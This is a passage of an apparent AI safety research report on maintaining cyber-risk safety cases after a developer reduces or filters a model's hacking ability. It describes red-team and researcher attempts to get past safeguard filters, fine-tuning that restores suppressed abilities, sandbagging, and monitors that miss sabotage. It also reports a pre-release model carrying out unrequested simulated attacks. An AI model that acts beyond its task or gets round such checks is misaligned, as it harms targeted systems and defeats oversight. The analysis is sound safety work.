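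What "not deliberately" excludes is also somewhat unclear, since ordinary programming tasks can teach some of the same skills. To keep those skills out, a developer might have to remove some of these tasks from training too, and customers would notice the difference in the model.

General progress also limits how long a reduction stays useful. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, cutting a model's cyber ability to a quarter would set it back only about nine months. The developer would have to repeat the reduction and the tests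 for each new model.

### Models that keep the ability behind safeguards

For its strongest models, Anthropic has kept cyberattack ability and controlled who can use it. Its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

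Fable 5 has the same cyber capabilities as Mythos 5, but Anthropic blocks it from cybersecurity tasks. Such blocking is easy to mistake for capability reduction. The title of Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is wrong in this way, though the article itself describes the block.

According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when the filter catches a cyber request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user can see the switch. This resembles a capability reduction for that request, because a weaker model answers it. The effect lasts only as long as the filter recognises the requests.

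The safeguards lower test scores far more than any change to a model's abilities that Anthropic has reported. In the tests for the Opus 4.8 system card, turning them on reduced Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0% and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%. Both models scored zero on the Firefox test with safeguards on. These runs used ordinary requests, though, with no attacker trying to get around the filter.

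Anthropic hired three outside firms to make such attempts on an earlier version of Opus 5, whose safeguards closely resemble Fable 5's. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Another found nothing in 16 hours. The third used an automated attacker, which failed in all 150 attempts at each task. 150 failures rule out only success rates above about 2% for that attacker.

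Real attackers have more time than this. According to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, researchers found a way around the filters soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and the American government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended everyone's access to both models until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Getting around the filters would have mattered much less if Fable 5 had lacked the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

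OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, one level above High, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported that month. The ability is still in the model. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs, according to The Next Web.

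These safeguards have practical advantages over capability reduction, because a developer can add them to a finished model, adjust them after release and lift them for defenders. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with the previous version, and says the protection is as strong as before. A developer would find it much harder to adjust a capability reduction this way after release. But because these models keep their cyberattack ability, a safety case for any of them would have to rely on control rather than inability.

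### Later models, and the missing repair

Anthropic's models kept improving at cyber tasks through the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every test. By November, the general-purpose Opus line had largely caught up. When Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%.

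According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more of the published flaws in the rediscovery test than Mythos 5.1, which scored about 78%, slightly below Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 performed roughly equally on Anthropic's other cyber tests. The rediscovery test may overstate the ability of all these models, because they could have read about some of the flaws during training. Even so, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, came close to Mythos 5.2, which it offers only to vetted organisations.

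Anthropic has since released cheaper models. In *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in the mid-priced Sonnet line to ship with cyber safeguards. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, had completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Anthropic's (2026) website summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 mention no attempt to reduce their cyber ability.

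On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic combined withholding a model with adding safeguards, two of the other responses to a defeater.

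No developer is publicly known to have repaired a formal safety case by reducing a capability. The closest known example is Opus 4.7, but Anthropic did not present the intervention as a response to a confirmed defeater, and it published no threshold that the reduced ability had to stay below.

Anthropic may not have had a formal claim about cyber ability to repair. thezvi noted in April that Anthropic had still not added cyber to the list of risks for which its safety policy sets thresholds. Three months later, the Opus 5 card's section on that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. The card reports cyber results separately, and Anthropic uses them to decide which safeguards to apply. Without a stated limit on cyber ability, a test could show that a model's ability had fallen, but not whether it had fallen far enough.

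## Which claims must the safety case support again after the change?

Safety engineers faced this question long before AI safety cases existed. A nuclear plant may run for decades, during which its owners replace equipment, find mistakes in old analyses and extend its working life. After each change, they have to work out which parts of the safety case still hold, a task called change-impact analysis.

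It is not always obvious which claims need to be supported again. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) points out that a change to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate evidence. An assumption that was sound in one setting may also be wrong in another.

### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), set out a method that later researchers still build on. They treat a safety case as a network of claims that depend on other claims, on evidence and on context, meaning the stated assumptions and operating conditions. The engineer works through five steps:

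1. Notice a change that could make the safety case invalid.
2. Mark the requirement, evidence or context that the change calls into question.
3. Follow the links from the marked item to everything that depends on it.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Rebuild the argument, from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

A repair can damage other parts of the argument, so the engineer has to trace its effects in the same way.

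In Kelly and McDermid's example, a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the program code puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and separate tests also support the five-second claim. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis software. The tests still support the claim with some margin, so the engineers could leave the argument unrepaired for a while, though it would be weaker. The best repair is probably to fix the software and run the analysis again. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, they would have to restate the 2.7-second claim, but the five-second claim would still hold.

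Only one tool was at fault there, and the reactor had not changed. Changing a model's weights undermines much more of the safety case, because nearly every test result in an inability argument comes from running those weights. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, changing an item of context challenges the claim attached to it and every claim below that one. The model version is part of the context for C1.1, the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk, so changing it could affect the whole cyber argument.

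The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so the engineer goes through the marked items and clears any that the change has not harmed. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no-impact" decision. For a changed model, this record may matter as much as the new test results, because a reviewer will want to know why the developer kept any of the old evidence.

*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 26 methods for updating safety cases and finds that they tend to flag more items than a change has damaged. Flagging too much is less of a fault with a language model, because nobody can trace exactly which abilities a change to the weights has affected. SANESAM, one of the more precise methods, treats every change as a change in the failure rates of hardware components, and a language model has no comparable rates.

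### The cyber template, claim by claim

The lower levels of the template by Goemans and colleagues cover one risk model, under claim C3.1 that the system would not help a technically minded amateur find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, serve as proxies for the real activity. The remaining claims are that these exercises are suitable proxies, that the model scored low on them, and that the testers elicited its best performance.

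| Claim | Effect of changing the model | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| C3: the chosen risk models include the easiest ways to cause harm | The list survives, but the order of difficulty may not | Tests of some harder risk models |
| C4 and C5.1: failing the proxy tasks means that the model lacks the real ability | In doubt, because the model may have learned to fail only tasks of this kind | Different kinds of task, including realistic whole attacks |
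| C5.2: the thresholds match human skill levels | Survives for the old tasks | Human scores on any new tasks |
| C6: the test arrangements cover the ways people would use the model | Probably survives | A recorded reason for keeping the same arrangements |
| C7.1: the model scored no higher than the threshold | Lost | A complete set of new results, with independent review |
| C8.1: the testers' elicitation was adequate | Lost, because they chose prompts and tools for the old model | A new search for prompts and tools, new fine-tuning and a reviewed record of both |
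| C8.2: the model was not sandbagging | Lost, and low scores now arouse less suspicion | Fine-tuning on the tested tasks |
| C8.x: inadequate elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons for missing an ability | Probably false | Relearning tests |

The safety case must support C3 again, which is easy to overlook because a list of attackers and targets does not depend on the model's weights. But testing only the easiest risk models, as Goemans and colleagues propose, assumes that a model that fails there will also fail at harder ones. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, whose skills tend to rise together, but a targeted reduction could break the pattern. For example, a model that can no longer exploit simple software flaws might still be able to get through a company's network using stolen passwords.

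The thresholds show how restoring support for one claim can weaken another. Human scores don't depend on the model, so C5.2 still holds after the change. But the developer needs tasks that it did not use while modifying the model, and there may be no human scores for those tasks. Using them would then restore support for C5.1 but weaken C5.2. Recruiting security professionals to try the new tasks could take longer than testing the model. A developer could avoid the delay by collecting human scores on the reserved tasks at the start.

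Averages also become less trustworthy. Defeater D5.2 in the template is that a combined score may not represent everything a model can do. Suppose half the exercises concern website flaws and half memory errors, and the threshold is 40%. The original model scores 50% on each half. After unlearning, it scores 10% on website flaws and still 50% on memory errors. The average of 30% is below the threshold, although the model is as good with memory errors as before. The developer should therefore report each kind of task separately and set a threshold for each.

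C8.x covers the two ways Goemans and colleagues expect tests to miss an ability: the testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform. They assume C8.x without giving evidence for it. Suppression is a third way tests can miss an ability, even when the testers try hard to elicit it with prompts and the model is not scheming. The new safety case therefore needs an extra claim that the reduction would survive any fine-tuning an attacker could do.

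Some of the old support for C8.2 also becomes less useful. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not get around fine-tuning without a sudden, large jump in its capabilities. They suggest watching how performance rises with size across a family of models, since a smooth trend is some evidence against such a jump. A deliberately weakened model should fall below its family's trend in cyber tests, so the trend can't help much in judging whether its low scores reflect its real ability.

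### Three old defeaters about elicitation

Three of the template's defeaters concern these claims. D8.1 is that testers may not know how other people have improved similar models, since some of those people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. D8.2 is that attackers may have better training examples than the testers. For instance, a government might own a private database of vulnerabilities. D8.3 is that a scheming model might get around fine-tuning.

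The panel of small language models used by Barrett and colleagues gave these defeaters a 62%, 73% and 19% chance of being confirmed. These figures are no more trustworthy than the panel's other estimates, but D8.2 is probably the most serious of the three for a changed model. Before the change, good examples could only improve the ability the model displayed, but now they might also restore the capability the developer tried to remove. A relearning test that uses public exercises could recover very little of that capability even if an agency with thousands of unpublished exploits could recover almost all of it.

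The conservative thresholds that Goemans and colleagues recommend would address D8.1 and D8.2 only if better techniques or data brought a small improvement. Che and colleagues found that tampering can restore nearly everything that representation rerouting removed. A margin large enough to cover that would be practical for few developers. It seems better to apply the threshold to the model's score after the relearning test, with a further margin for attackers who have better data.

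D8.3 changes little, because it concerns a model's strategy. Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. But part of their discussion of fine-tuning applies even to a model with no strategy. A suppressed ability could look absent because the worked examples suit the model badly, or because what it learns from them doesn't carry over to new tasks.

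### Claims about biology and loss of control

A full safety case would place C1.1 beside similar claims for other dangers. Goemans and colleagues mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the system. They add a claim that the list covers every major danger and that the combined risk is acceptable. A developer who changes a model because of its cyber ability has to check all of these claims again, because the evidence for them came from the old weights.

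Training aimed at one subject can affect behaviour in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety, then measured refusals in seven areas. The models could also become more willing to comply in areas the training had not targeted. Removing refusals about safety had the larger effect on unrelated areas such as bias. This is only indirect evidence about capability reduction, because the experiment removed refusals rather than abilities, but it is a good reason to repeat the refusal tests.

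How much testing the developer must repeat depends on the argument behind each claim. If the biology claim is that the model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon, unlearning hacking is unlikely to have made it false. A shorter set of biology tests may then be enough, unless the developer later used new data to repair the model's general abilities. If the claim instead depends on the model refusing dangerous requests, the developer needs to retest those refusals in full, including with people trying to get around them.

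The change could lower or raise the risk of loss of control. A model that is worse at breaking into computers may be less able to escape its restrictions. But some developers use one model to check another's work, and a model that has become worse at spotting security flaws may also miss sabotage in code. The change could then weaken a safety case for a different system, which the team making the change might not think to check.

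Companies that build products on the model have a similar problem and less information. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update a model without notice, so its customers cannot freeze the version they assessed. A bank that uses the model to look for flaws in its software would want to know that the developer had reduced that skill. Customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, but frontier developers do not currently provide one.

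### New doubts that come with the change

Changing the model also creates defeaters that did not apply to the original model. The developer should add at least four of these to the safety case before any reviewer raises them.

The most obvious problem is that the ability may return. This casts doubt on C2.1, the claim that the system would not help conventional attackers even without safeguards, and equally on any new claim that the model cannot carry out novel attacks. Relearning tests provide the main evidence that the ability will not return.

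Reviewers may also suspect that the developer fitted the model to the tests. Reserved tasks help address this concern, as does a complete record of the modified versions the developer tried. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether the reported version was the first attempt or one of many that happened to score best.

The change may also have made the model's safety behaviour worse, which would mostly undermine the claims about other dangers. An unchanged overall refusal rate does not rule out this defeater, because the model might now refuse more harmless requests and fewer dangerous ones. The developer needs to measure the refusal rates for harmless and dangerous requests separately.

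Finally, the original weights still exist. C1.1 concerns the deployed system, so it could be true of the changed model while the dangerous version remained on the same servers. Somebody could steal the old weights, or an employee could deploy them by mistake. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that assessments of changes passed on to later systems must account for derived assets and for old versions that people can still access. For a language model, these could include saved checkpoints, customers' fine-tuned versions and smaller models distilled from the original.

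Deleting every copy of the original model would prevent anyone from using it, but the developer has good reasons to keep one. It needs the original for comparison tests and may want to offer it to vetted defenders. If it keeps a copy, it must support a new claim that only a named group can access any version with the dangerous capability. An inventory of copies, access records and tests of the servers' security could serve as evidence. This is a control argument, so the developer could not rely on inability alone even if the new model had lost the capability completely.

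### What the confidence arithmetic shows

Barrett and colleagues put numbers on C2.2.1, the claim in their invented case that the developer would detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. The simpler of their two methods multiplies the confidence in each part:

$$0.8 \times (0.6 \times 0.8) \times (0.9 \times 0.9) \times (0.8 \times 0.7) \approx 0.17$$

The first 0.8 is the confidence that no time is lost between the stages. The brackets stand for detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown. Each bracket contains the confidence in the claim based on the evidence, followed by the confidence in the side-claim that makes the evidence relevant.

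Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting D1, the doubt about late detection, would raise the 0.6 to 0.85, which would make the total 0.25. But changing the model does not refute D1, so the developer cannot claim that total.

It can't really claim the 0.17 either. Barrett and colleagues calculated that figure without considering defeaters, and they call the confidence attached to an unsupported claim "meaningless". Their second, more cautious method adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts here total 1.5, so the confidence is zero. Refuting D1 would reduce the total to 1.25, which still gives a confidence of zero.

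Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the 0.17 is usable. The developer reduces the model's ability and adds a separate claim, held with a confidence of 0.6, that the model cannot carry out novel attacks. Suppose also that either claim would be enough to support C2.2, the claim of no risk from novel attacks. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is true is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.17) \approx 0.67$$

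If the inability and monitoring claims are not independent, the answer could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.77. It is 0.60 if the monitoring claim is true only when the inability claim is also true, and 0.77 if the two are never true together. The lower end seems more realistic, because a model inventive enough to carry out novel attacks despite the developer's efforts might also be good at producing attacks the monitors miss.

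Even 0.60 may be too high. The inability claim depends on suitable tasks, suitable thresholds, accurate results, adequate elicitation and the absence of sandbagging. If the developer has 0.9 confidence in each of these five, multiplying them gives only 0.59, and the developer must still defend the claim that novel attacks require the skills in the tests. The monitoring claim alone does not fully support C2.2, because the invented case also needs its claim about the cost of a week-long attack.

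In the illustration, the safety case depends mainly on the inability argument. If confidence in monitoring is 17% and the two claims are independent, the developer would need about 94% confidence in inability to reach 95% overall. Keeping the old monitoring argument would therefore hardly make the new inability argument easier to write.

### Objections to the numbers

Barrett and colleagues themselves raise several objections to such calculations. The methods assume that claims are independent, but the same team and budget may affect detection, revision and shutdown. The methods also treat every claim as necessary and equally important. Many of the inputs are personal judgements, often about future events.

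Multiplying confidence levels also penalises developers who divide a claim into smaller ones. If one developer makes a single claim with 90% confidence, and another divides it into three claims with 95% confidence in each, the second developer's overall confidence is only about 86%. Yet the second case may deserve more trust, because a reviewer can check each step. Assurance 2.0 lets users adjust the result for this, but the size of the adjustment is another personal judgement.

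Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these calculations mainly for comparisons and "what if" questions, and Barrett and colleagues agree. The 0.67 is acceptable as a rough guide to where new evidence would help most, but an executive should not read it as a 67% chance that the model is safe.

Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether dealing with a defeater should only restore the confidence people had before it was raised, or increase it. Their example assumes an increase, from 0.6 to 0.85. One argument for an increase is that a claim that has survived a serious challenge deserves more trust than one that nobody has challenged.

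The answer seems to depend on whether the original figure already allowed for the doubt. If it did, 0.6 should be the average of the confidence after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. Barrett and colleagues give D1 a 75% chance of being sustained, so the confidence left in that case, *x*, would satisfy:

$$0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75x = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.52$$

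If an investigation had confirmed that novel attacks stay hidden for weeks, the developer would still be 52% confident of detecting all of them within a day. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the 0.6 did not allow for D1. If so, refuting D1 should only have restored the 0.6.

After a repair that changes the model, the developer should work out its confidence in the new argument from the new evidence. The original confidence applied to a different system and a different argument, so it can't be restored. The new figure could be lower than the original.

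### Arguing from a model that someone has already assessed

A developer who has lost this much evidence may try a shortcut and argue that the changed model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues write that AI developers often compare a system with existing people or software that nobody formally certified. They warn that this weakens the deductive basis of a safety case, which then relies more on statistics and on generalising from examples.

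The argument needs two premises: the new model is no riskier than the old one, and the old one's risk is acceptable. If the old model is the original, the second premise fails for cyber risk, because the defeater broke the original model's safety case.

For dangers other than cyber risk, the original model can be a good comparison. If its biology claim was sound, the developer can evaluate both models and show that the changed one scores no higher on tests of biological weapons knowledge and refuses dangerous requests at least as reliably. The developer could then keep the old claim without rebuilding the whole argument. For cyber risk, the comparison needs to be with a different model that has passed an assessment, as when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3.

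Similar scores are only limited evidence that two models are equally capable. Suppose the assessed model and the changed one each solve 6 of 60 independent tasks. By the usual approximation, the changed model's true success rate could be about 11 percentage points higher than the assessed model's. The developer has to decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, then run enough tests to rule out anything larger.

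Small differences can also build up when each model is compared with the one before it. If every release were 5% riskier than the previous one, and the tests were too coarse to detect the increase, then ten releases later the model would be about 63% riskier than the original. Comparing every new model with the same early one would prevent this. But the early model's assessment may be out of date, because attackers now have better tools to use with it.

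OpenAI has made a version of this argument into a rule. Under a footnote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, models distilled, fine-tuned or quantised from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. (Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.) *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, quotes the footnote and counts it as an unannounced weakening because OpenAI's list of changes did not mention it.

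The rule is fairly sensible for quantising and ordinary distillation, which usually produce a model weaker than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuning, which can greatly improve a particular skill. It would be a poor fit for a model that had fallen below High only because its developer had suppressed an ability. Fine-tuning is the easiest way to restore such an ability, and under the footnote the fine-tuned model would ordinarily need no further measures. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and a model with a suppressed ability ought to be one of them.

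## What can reopen the case after release, and what do the rules require?

A repaired safety case can fail months after release even if the developer never changes the weights again. C2.1, the claim about conventional attacks, concerns what attackers could do with the model in a realistic setting. That setting changes as people build better tools, buy more computing power and collect new training data.

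In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. With poorer tools, the same weights might have stayed below the Critical threshold.

### What can change when the weights do not

Goemans and colleagues note that a web browser, agent software (a program that lets a model plan, act and see the results) and fine-tuning can each greatly improve a model's performance. They would therefore test an attacker who builds an agent around the model separately from one who types questions into a chat window. But a year after release, attackers will use whatever software exists by then, including tools that weren't available for the developer's tests.

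A modest improvement in agent software could cancel a capability reduction. Take the earlier example of a thirty-step attack, where cutting the success rate at each step from 98% to 90% lowers the chance of completing the attack from 55% to 4%. Suppose someone then writes software that notices every failed step and lets the model try it once more, with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing the attack becomes:

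$$\left(1-(1-0.9)^2\right)^{30} = 0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

The weakened model would complete the attack more often than the original did without the software. Real mistakes are harder to notice and undo, so this probably overstates the effect.

Retrieved documents can replace knowledge that the developer removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. A developer that tests a model offline and later gives it web search has therefore changed the conditions under which the inability claim held.

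Extra computing power per task can also matter. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 only at the shorter time limit, so a comparison between models at one compute limit may not hold at another.

Fine-tuning by users is the most direct way to restore a suppressed ability, as the recovery experiments showed. The safety case may have relied on the developer offering no fine-tuning service at release. Launching one later would make that assumption false, even though the developer's own copy of the model hadn't changed.

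Later training updates often change the model's weights for reasons unrelated to the dangerous capability. Training the model to write better software might restore some of its skill at exploiting flaws, much as Opus 5 improved at cyberattacks without deliberate cyber training. Running a short set of cyber tests on every update would catch a large rise in that skill, but the developer would need new tests once it had adjusted an update to pass the old ones.

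A developer's options for responding to these changes depend on how it released the model. A developer that hosts the model can withdraw a tool, limit the computing power per request, close the fine-tuning service or go back to an earlier version. It cannot control the outside software that customers connect to the model, but it can end a customer's access.

If the weights are public, the developer can do none of this to the copies that other people hold, and can do little beyond warning defenders. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and more future-proof risk modelling. In practice, the developer would have to set its danger threshold low enough to allow for years of improvements in tools and fine-tuning.

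### Linking measurements to claims

Cârlan and others proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. In these, the developer keeps measuring certain indicators after release, links each one to the claim that depends on it, and decides in advance which result will start a review. Any safety case needs updating, but without these links somebody has to notice that a piece of news matters and work out which claim it affects.

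The indicators and triggers below are invented, but they show what such links could look like for a model with reduced cyber ability.

| Indicator | Claim that depends on it | Result that starts a review |
|---|---|---|
| The best results that outsiders get from similar models with new agent software | C8.1: the testers' elicitation was adequate | Outsiders beat the testers' own method by five points |
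| Published attacks on the method that the developer used to reduce the ability | The reduction would survive an attacker's fine-tuning | Someone restores the ability in a model treated the same way |
| The cost of one attempt at a long attack | Attackers can afford only a limited number of attempts | The cost falls to a tenth |
| The time between the start of an AI-enabled attack and its discovery | Monitoring detects novel attacks within one day | An attack goes unnoticed for longer than a day |

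The first indicator is the easiest to collect. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch GitHub, other technical communities, and public leaderboards for AI agents, including Cybench's. Evaluators would still miss secret improvements, which D8.1 covers.

A measurement after release could reopen C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Suppose a developer has responded to D1, the doubt about late detection, by making its model worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and now argues that novel attacks require those skills. A supporting claim is that, with the best available agent software, the model can solve no more than 1% of a certain kind of hacking task. Every month after release, the developer tests the model on 100 previously unused tasks of this kind. If the model solves four or more, a review starts.

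The choice of four is a compromise between false alarms and missed warnings:

| Successes that start a review | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the true rate stays at 1% | Chance of a review in any one month, if the true rate has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 63% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 20% | 74% |

Suppose that in the fifth month someone publishes free agent software that retries failed steps, and the model solves six of the 100 tasks with it. If the true rate were still 1%, a result this high would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so the supporting claim is almost certainly false.

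C2.2 has lost its support, and so has C1.1, the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk. C2.2 may still be true, because the six solved exercises are not novel attacks.

The reviewers could retest the model with the old software to see whether the new software explains the rise. If it does, the developer might reduce the model's skills further, add safeguards and make a control argument, or weaken its safety claim. The developer's revision and emergency protocols (E2.2 and E2.3) should already specify who decides and whether the model stays online in the meantime.

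This indicator avoids the problem behind D1 because the developer measures the model's ability and doesn't have to notice an attack first. Waiting for a real attack could delay a review by weeks. But the monthly test covers only the skills the developer thought novel attacks would need, so a new attack that needed neither skill would leave the scores unchanged.

### How the rules treat reassessment

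Existing rules already cover some of this maintenance. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although this is not conclusive proof.

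OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the High and Critical levels, was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Document | Response to unacceptable risk | What leads to a new assessment | Who checks |
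|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Safety or security measures, followed by a new assessment | Test results at set points, monitoring after release, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |
| Frontier Governance Framework | No deployment unless further measures reduce the risk enough | A material change in abilities, riskier uses or integrations, a serious incident | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, with a company board responsible for oversight in the EU |
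| Preparedness Framework | Safeguards before release at High, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tests during development and before deployment | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, executives decide and a board committee oversees |

OpenAI doesn't name capability reduction as a response in the governance framework. For cyber risk, the Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds prescribes safeguards, security controls and, at the Critical level, a halt. The Code's opening principles come closer, encouraging targeted methods that reduce a risk while preserving beneficial abilities, such as reducing biosecurity risk without unduly harming biomedical work. Capability reduction would fit that description, but so would a narrow filter. The Code acknowledges that targeted methods take more effort than blunter ones.

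A developer could still use capability reduction under OpenAI's thresholds by arguing that the changed model falls below High or Critical. The model would then need fewer safeguards, so the developer would have a reason to treat a suppressed ability as absent. OpenAI's planned response to sandbagging would also be a useful precaution for models with suppressed abilities. If a model underperforms in tests, evaluators must either overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do.

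### What counts as unacceptable

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Definitions can differ widely even within one company. The risks covered by OpenAI's governance framework include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A novel cyberattack that cost $5 billion and hurt nobody would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

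OpenAI also uses "novel" more broadly than Goemans and colleagues do. In OpenAI's framework, novel cyber operations include those that use new zero-days, but the cyber template seems to treat such operations as conventional if the technique is familiar. A developer that moved evidence from one framework to the other would have to check which kind of attack the evidence was about.

If a policy has no cyber threshold, a rise in a model's cyber ability does not by itself cross any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's policy appeared to have no cyber threshold in mid-2026.

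### When must a developer test again?

The Code covers several of the changes that can occur without new weights. Developers who sign it commit to lighter tests throughout a model's life. They may schedule these by time, user access, the computing power available to the running model or its "affordances", such as the tools it can use. They should also consider the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The test results can lead to a deeper or full assessment, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the parts of earlier work that are still appropriate. The "no-impact" records that Kelly and McDermid recommend would show which parts those are.

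Signatories also commit to review their whole safety framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have good reason to think it has become inadequate. One such reason given in the Code is that a safety measure has become materially less effective. A published method for reversing the kind of unlearning the developer used would probably qualify. The Code also lists a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, so an accident at one company may oblige another to re-examine its own safety case.

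OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because agent software and elicitation techniques keep improving. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers in a dynamic safety case if each had a measurement and someone responsible for checking it.

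The rest of OpenAI's commitments on reassessment are looser. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will update its safety report after a new assessment if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk have been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether an update is needed. But it considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

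The first exception is sound only if "abilities" includes what the model can do with new tools. The second exception makes less sense if customers can keep using the old model after its successor is released. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests from time to time, such as when it releases an updated model, and this wording gives it more freedom than a fixed schedule would.

The third exception could cause particular trouble after a capability reduction. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, lists comparable benchmark performance among the grounds for calling one model similarly safe to another. A model with a suppressed cyber ability could match a harmless model on ordinary benchmarks and still become dangerous after a little fine-tuning. A developer that wants to use the exception for such a model should put both models through the same relearning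 test and compare the results.

### Who checks, and how soon?

According to the same article, the Code normally requires independent external evaluators unless the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception could let a model with a suppressed ability go untested by outsiders.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to regulators. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. The reporting requirement does little about D1, because a developer cannot report an attack that nobody has noticed.

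The commitment to document relevant information before any incident happens is more useful for late detection. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* warns that by the time a developer learns of an incident, the information that explains it may be lost or overwritten. If novel attacks can stay hidden for months, the developer should keep its records at least that long. Otherwise, it may learn of an attack and be unable to tell whether its model was involved, which would leave C2.2 unsupported.

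OpenAI's own checks may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds the framework first set out, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also promised stronger monitoring across development and earlier safeguards.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

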